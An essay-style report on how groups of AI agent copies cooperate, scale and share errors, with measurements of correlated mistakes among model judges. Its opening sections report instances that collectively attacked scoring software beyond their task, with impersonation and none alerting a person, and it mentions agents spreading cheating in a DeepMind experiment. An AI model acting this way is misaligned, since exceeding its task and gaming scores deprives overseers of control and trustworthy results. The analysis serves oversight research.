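| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another instance | 25 |
| Restarting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other instances | 21 |

The instances could not correct the mistake by sharing information, because none of them had the fact they needed. OpenAI's system shut each one down after it submitted an answer, so none learned its score and reported it to the others.

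The group did correct some other mistakes. When the instances' machines began to restart unexpectedly, one theory was that they were short of memory, and the group abandoned it after many instances reported restarts without a shortage. Another instance predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and others rejected its theory when the prediction failed. Instances could see and report evidence against these theories, but the belief about scoring produced no such evidence. Copies of one model may also be less likely than different reasoners to question an inference that they would all have drawn.

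The group moved very quickly once it had chosen a direction. Of the 533 instances that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Participation had been about 20% until an instance confirmed a discovery that made the attack practical. Many instances noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators describe only one that refused altogether, and found none that tried to alert a person. In Shen and colleagues' consultancies, colleagues ignored warnings, but here the instances with doubts rarely gave any warning.

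### Did the copies treat each other's tasks as their own?

Goedecke's claim fits some of these findings better than others. The instances usually shared discoveries without any clear benefit to their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw only a few explicit trades. They did not notice any instance free-riding, for example by persuading others to work on a task that only it needed to finish. One instance set up an experiment whose result it would never see, after reasoning that this would help the others but not itself. The instances in this group therefore did not need a private reward to cooperate.

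The instances did keep track of whose task was whose. In their reasoning, they referred to "our task" and "peers" and described some kinds of help as altruistic, which implies that the helper and the helped have separate interests. Their choices reflected the same distinction. The instance that first proposed a series of risky experiments deleted its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn.

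Volunteers were often instances that had little budget left or believed their own task was already lost. Some needed persuading. One agreed to an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another instance replied that it had nothing to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant instance weighed its unused budget against fairness and its earlier promise, and apparently went ahead, though the investigators could not confirm this.

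Employees who argued this way would seem unusually loyal. Even so, the group had to recruit volunteers, remind them of promises and answer their objections, which takes time and can fail. A unified mind would only have to decide which experiments were worth the loss.

### Training copies to cooperate

An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents accepted assignments so readily. Wijk and colleagues did not pursue this explanation because the training was outside the scope of their inquiry.

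The newsletter Understanding AI summarizes interviews with Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built systems for poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy. Brown said OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to achieve goals together. He found this difficult because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and incoming messages disrupted their work.

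Copies of those earlier models also had identical weights but cooperated poorly, so cooperation also depends on what a model has learned about working with others. This supports the view that training could remove part of the loss in the hidden-profile experiments, although Brown's remarks are a developer's description of its own work and include no measurements.

Researchers outside OpenAI are working on the same skills. Stengel-Eskin's *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills* describes using games between a speaker and a listener to train models to express the right degree of confidence, respond sensibly to both good and bad persuasion, and describe their reasoning honestly. These skills, if they can be taught, should help receivers give each message the right weight, which exact copying cannot do. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) gives instructions for training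 small models to communicate, with an example that costs about $50 to run. It cautions that adding agents complicates the whole system by changing each agent's context and budget.

Cooperation can also spread bad behaviour. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents working on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, the cheating suddenly spread, and other agents tried to counter it. *Understanding AI* warns that a model trained to be collaborative may be easy to exploit when it meets unfamiliar agents on the internet.

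According to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese report of one of the interviews, Brown attributes the July incident to the model's goals and not to the use of many agents. In this account, cooperative agents can apply their skill to the right task or pursue the wrong reward together. That is a fair point about the attack as a whole, but it does not explain the duplicated work, the overwritten code or the impersonation, which would have hampered the group even if it had been working on something useful.

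### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Virani (2026) reports in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* that OpenAI started 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September 2026 and that they returned an answer 88 hours later. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and a mathematical institute had offered a million dollars for settling it. Virani mentions a continuing dispute over how much human mathematicians' work had guided OpenAI to its starting point.

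The 10,000 agents used about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. If no token was counted twice, the average agent's work would have filled a million-token context window 13 times, and the whole group's work would have filled 130,000 windows. No agent could have held more than a tiny part of the group's work in its context, so the agents must have relied on messages, summaries or stored files, as a large human institution does.

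Brown discussed the effort in an interview that Patel published as *Noam Brown* (2026). The report by 许 lists the losses he acknowledged from communication, repeated work and splitting context between agents. Still, he said the agents could work out their own division of labour, checks and hierarchy. He gave less than 10% of the credit to using many agents and most of it to the strength of the underlying model. He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive.

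The effort is therefore good evidence that a very large group of copies can work together without collapsing, but weak evidence that the group achieved something a single instance could not have done with more time. Mathematics also suits such a group unusually well, because the goal is clear, progress depends mainly on thought, and other agents can check a proposed proof step by step. The instances in July had no comparable way to check their beliefs about the scorer.

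### Parallel agents in ordinary work

Developers have reported more modest results for smaller groups. In results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5.5, as described by Understanding AI, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and further agents added much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer, so the extra copies in that test mostly saved time.

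Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how quickly the benefit of extra copies declines. Economists describe this with a number λ, the "stepping on toes" parameter. In the usual form of the model, N workers together achieve

N^λ

times as much as one worker in the same period. If λ is 1, doubling the workers doubles the output. Ord puts λ for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents between 0.5 and 0.7, so that 100 agents would do the work of between 10 and 25.

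Ord notes that economists' estimates for human teams are similar. If he is right, copies of one model have so far shown no clear advantage over people by this measure. The comparison is rough, however, because λ also reflects steps that must wait for earlier ones, which slow even a perfectly coordinated team.

A September 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, gives more favourable results. Understanding AI reports that its teams scored higher than single agents on some tests, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and that one task was finished only by a team. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check progress along the way. The paper covers only a few examples, so it is unclear how widely these results apply.

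Other groups have lost time to organizing themselves. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which Olam Labs and the start-up investor Y Combinator gave 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a civilization in the game. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and the group abandoned many of its ambitious plans. Later, four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. The testers said this felt similar to their experience with coding agents.

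A single three-hour game is little more than an anecdote, but the wheat example does isolate one cause of bureaucracy. The four agents spent far more effort assigning the job than the job itself required, even though they had the same weights and a common objective. In human offices, people often attribute such excessive procedure to rivalry or the wish to avoid blame.

In a separate contest between teams of ten, a software fault stopped players from breaking blocks. The GPT-6.1 Sol agents diagnosed the fault and shared workarounds, while several Claude Opus 5.5 agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. Each team consisted of copies of a single model, so the difference came from how each model investigated a failure and shared what it learned.

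## Measurements of shared error: what is lost without independent judgement

Dividing work among people causes the failures described so far, but it also protects an organization by letting separate people catch one another's mistakes, as Boisjoly nearly did before the Challenger launch. A unified mind has no independent members to check its judgement. It can use everything it knows in every decision, but its mistaken beliefs can also affect every decision.

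### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose three reviewers check a design, and each misses a certain fault 10% of the time. If they err independently, all three miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Now suppose that half the time they share one judgement, perhaps because they all learned from the same textbook, and otherwise judge independently. The chance that all three miss the fault is then

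0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, fifty times higher. If they always share one judgement it is 10%, and the extra reviewers add nothing.

In general, n reviewers who each miss a fault with probability m, and who share one judgement a fraction q of the time, all miss it with probability

qm + (1−q)mⁿ

Extra reviewers shrink only the second term. With q at one half, a thousand reviewers would still miss the fault 5% of the time.

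Correlated error is the tendency of two judges to be wrong on the same cases. A correlation of 0 means knowing one judge's errors does not help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means they always err together. In this simple model, the correlation between any two reviewers equals q.

Judges can also err together because some cases are hard for everyone, even if they share no misconception. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) models this kind of error. In its model, with a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all reviewers miss a fault is 3.9% for three reviewers and 1.4% for nine. Extra reviewers still help, but far less than independent ones would.

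### How often models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model share most of their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which small models made rough numerical estimates. On the first of four sets of questions, the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, and those in answers from different models at 0.59. After the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between copies. Averaging the answers of many copies removes this random part but not the shared error.

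Larger models also repeat their own errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) took three more answers from a model for each trivia question. All three agreed with the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of the eight made by Sonnet, a Claude model. These numbers are small, but *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a much larger study in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The paper itself finds that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, so a model can agree with itself more without being right more often.

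Using models from different companies reduces shared error less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers.

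Recent leading models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their errors correlated at 0.56. A standard formula converts n judges with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

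n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Three judges at 0.56 are worth about 1.4. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine somewhat older models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. By the same formula, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some "errors" were on ambiguous cases. But even on cases where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent judges.

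Groups of people were about twice as independent in Kohli's comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a larger gap in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

The table applies the simple model to these measurements. The figures in the last column are for three reviewers who each miss a fault 10% of the time and who share one judgement for a fraction of the time equal to the correlation. The tasks differ, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the effect.

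| Judges | Task | Correlation of errors | Chance that all three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | Any | 0 | 0.1% |
| Human forecasters | Forecasting | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 to 3% |
| Nine models from seven families | Relating two sentences | 0.39 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better response | 0.56 | 5.6% |
| Different small models | Rough estimates | 0.59 | 5.9% |
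| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasting | 0.77 | 7.7% |
| Copies of one small model | Rough estimates | 0.91 | 9.1% |

Some measurements are lower. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that Claude's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.12 across 62 tasks, while the errors of a group of other models correlated at 0.90. A designer's choice of models to combine can therefore matter a great deal.

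Some apparent shared errors come from faults in the tests. Experts who audited six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) traced 63% of the supposed errors they examined to the benchmarks themselves, which contained wrong solutions and ambiguous questions. When an answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 3% of a key were wrong, and judges who scored 92% by that key otherwise erred independently, their measured errors would still correlate at about 0.36, compared with the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found. Mistakes in the key also make up a larger share of the recorded errors of more accurate models, so they may explain part of the rise in correlation with ability. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed their result for ten weaker models, but those models made so many errors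 of their own that the check is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

### Reviewing one's own work

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well models find faults in existing work. It used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each containing five planted errors. Claude reviewed them in fresh sessions, without the conversation that had produced them, and models from OpenAI and Google also reviewed them.

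One fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85, or 56.7%, and missed 65. Independent reviewers with the same success rates would have missed about 54, so the two models' misses were somewhat correlated. Two Claude reviews together found 64 errors, or 42.7%. Other pairings of the same reviews gave lower totals, but a mixed pair always found more than a pair of Claude reviews.

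The gain may not come entirely from using a different model, because GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer. Of the 145 errors that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Claude's fresh reviews scored higher than every outside model's on code but lower than all of them on the tutorials. The study has one author, and a program matched the findings to the planted errors. Song also warns that some records of Claude's reviews cannot be checked.

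Starting a fresh session has a limited effect on review quality. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) scored Claude's reviews on a measure that rewards finding real errors and penalizes false alarms. Claude scored 28.6 in a fresh session, 27.1 with a single review in the original session, and 21.7 when it reviewed a second time in that session. The first two scores are not reliably different. Song had earlier claimed a clearer advantage for fresh sessions but withdrew the claim after finding that the advantage came from one run.

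Liu tested models on problems with definite answers. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate solutions to each of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and Liu compared several ways of choosing among them. Qwen's most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, and the answer chosen by a model that scored the candidates was right 30.0% of the time. A panel of other models from several developers solved each problem without seeing the candidates, and its most common answer was right 56.7% of the time, the best possible result with those candidates. On graduate science questions, the panel was right only 35.9% of the time, against 33.3% for Qwen's most common answer.

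The difference probably depends on how many wrong answers are possible. Wrong answers in competition mathematics are spread over many numbers, so models that agree are usually right. The whole panel never agreed on the same wrong answer to the 2024 problems, but it did on 3% of the science questions and 14.3% of the general knowledge questions, most of which offered ten choices. Voting can't reveal a mistake that every member makes. A decision to launch or wait has only two possible answers, so it is more like the multiple-choice questions than the competition problems.

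### The case for many different minds

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep discoveries will come from diverse groups of AI agents rather than one superintelligence. They draw on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a group of solvers with different methods can outperform a group of the best individual solvers if the problem is hard enough. The best solvers often think alike and get stuck in the same place, where someone with another method can continue.

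Diversity also keeps unpopular ideas alive. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers persisted and eventually showed that bacteria were the cause. Singer and Garzino Demo add that some members of a group can be bold while others are careful, whereas one investigator would find it difficult to be both. They expect AI groups to gain these benefits with little of the friction that disagreement causes among people.

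This last expectation looks too optimistic, given how badly loyal copies shared facts in the hidden-profile experiments. The argument is also about discovery, where one success can make up for many failures, but it still applies to accidents because only one reviewer has to find a fault for the others to learn of it. The result about diverse groups, however, applies only to problems hard enough that individual solvers get stuck. A superhuman mind that found most of an institution's problems easy would gain little from working with others on those, and the argument would apply only to the rest.

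Singer and Garzino Demo suggest three sources of diversity: more randomness in a model's outputs, different instructions, and different underlying models. The measurements give little support to the first two. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and increased the randomness, but the nine judges were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.9. Using different models offers more independence, but the correlations between different companies' models suggest that today's leading models are not different enough. Singer and Garzino Demo have in mind deeper differences, such as training on separate texts or using other designs, and there is much less evidence about those.

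### Withholding information on purpose

Human institutions often protect a check by keeping information from the checker. Authors do not choose their peer reviewers, and in many drug trials neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the drug. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026), from the University of Southampton, proposes building such barriers into groups of AI agents. An agent with no tool for opening a file cannot read it, whereas a person might ignore a rule against doing so.

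Waites built a document-writing system in which one agent drafts text from source material. A second, the fact-checker, compares every claim with the sources and returns the draft if any are unsupported. A third judges whether the argument is clear and complete. It cannot open the sources, so it cannot fill gaps in the draft from its own reading. Over 474 tasks, the fact-checker rejected 52% of the 733 documents it examined. In one task, the sources could not support the literature review Waites requested. The first draft invented themes, which the fact-checker rejected. By the fourth attempt, the drafting agent refused to invent any and proposed alternatives.

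These results suggest, but do not show, that the barriers caused the improvement, because Waites did not compare the system with a single agent or with a group that could see everything. A rejection rate near one half is not evidence that the rejections were right. The system also wrote the paper about itself, under Waites's direction, which makes an independent test more necessary.

All the agents were Claude 4.5 models. Barriers between them can stop a checker from adopting the writer's reasoning or trusting sources the reader will not see, but they cannot remove a misconception the agents learned in training. Song's experiment roughly indicates how much hiding information helps by itself. Withholding the original request from outside reviewers raised the scores of the two weaker models by two or three points and did not help GPT-5.4.

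Barriers between reviewers also recreate silos, so the sensible compromise is to share evidence but withhold opinions. Reviewers need the test results to check a plan, but learning that everyone else has already approved it gives them a reason to agree, as the agents did when they approved a colleague's code without raising the conflict in it. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) applies this compromise by having outside models solve the original problem without seeing the first model's proposed answers.

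### How far a single mind can replace the outsider

Defenders of the single mind can reply that it would make fewer mistakes than a person. If it made few enough, it would not need a second opinion on any one decision. To match three independent reviewers who each miss a fault 10% of the time, it would have to miss the fault only 0.1% of the time, making it a hundred times as reliable as each of them. But people's errors are not independent either. If reviewers' errors correlate as forecasters' do, all three miss the fault 1 to 3% of the time, and a mind three to nine times as reliable as one reviewer would match them. Kohli's results support this reply, since the best single model roughly equalled the panel of nine on one set of sentences and beat it on the others.

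The reply is weaker when one mind makes the same kind of decision in many places. If 1,000 chemical plants have the same hidden fault, and each plant's safety team independently misses it 2% of the time, about 20 teams miss it and the other 980 can warn them. A single mind that misses 1% of such faults does better on average, but when it misses one, it misses it at all 1,000 plants, and nobody is left to warn them. A lower error rate would make these failures less frequent, but each would still affect every plant. The July 2026 instances likewise had no outsider to correct their false belief about the scorer.

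Singer and Garzino Demo doubt that a mind can provide an independent check by arguing against itself. If a model's training left out a certain chemical interaction, they argue, its internal critic will usually lack that knowledge too. Self-criticism can still catch slips, such as a wrong sum or a forgotten instruction, because a second attempt may not repeat them. But it lowers only the part of the miss rate that varies between attempts. If the misses of three copies correlate at 0.91, using two of them to review the first reduces the miss rate from 10% to 9.1%. A superhuman mind might be much better at questioning its own assumptions, but tests of current models can't show how much better.

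The mind could also consult outside judges, which answers the arithmetic best, provided that the judges are really different. Hossain and colleagues found that errors by leading models and by small open models correlated at only 0.07, and this makes a weak judge surprisingly useful. If two judges are wrong with probabilities a and b, and their errors correlate at ρ, they are both wrong with probability

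ab + ρ√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

Two leading models that are each wrong 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, are both wrong in about 4.8% of cases. A leading model and a small one that is wrong 34% of the time are both wrong in only about 3.6%. The small model therefore catches more of the leading model's mistakes, but it disagrees with the leading model in about 35% of cases, while two leading models disagree in about 6%. Someone would have to investigate each disagreement, and most would be the small model's mistake. A superhuman mind would have a stronger reason to dismiss such an adviser, since it would nearly always be right to do so.

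How much outside advice helps depends partly on who decides when to ask for it. A mind that consults others only when it feels unsure will not ask about its confident mistakes. A rule could instead require outside review of all important decisions and let the reviewer block any of them. But the reviewer would need enough of the mind's information to judge each decision, and if that information filled thousands of context windows, someone would have to choose which parts to send.
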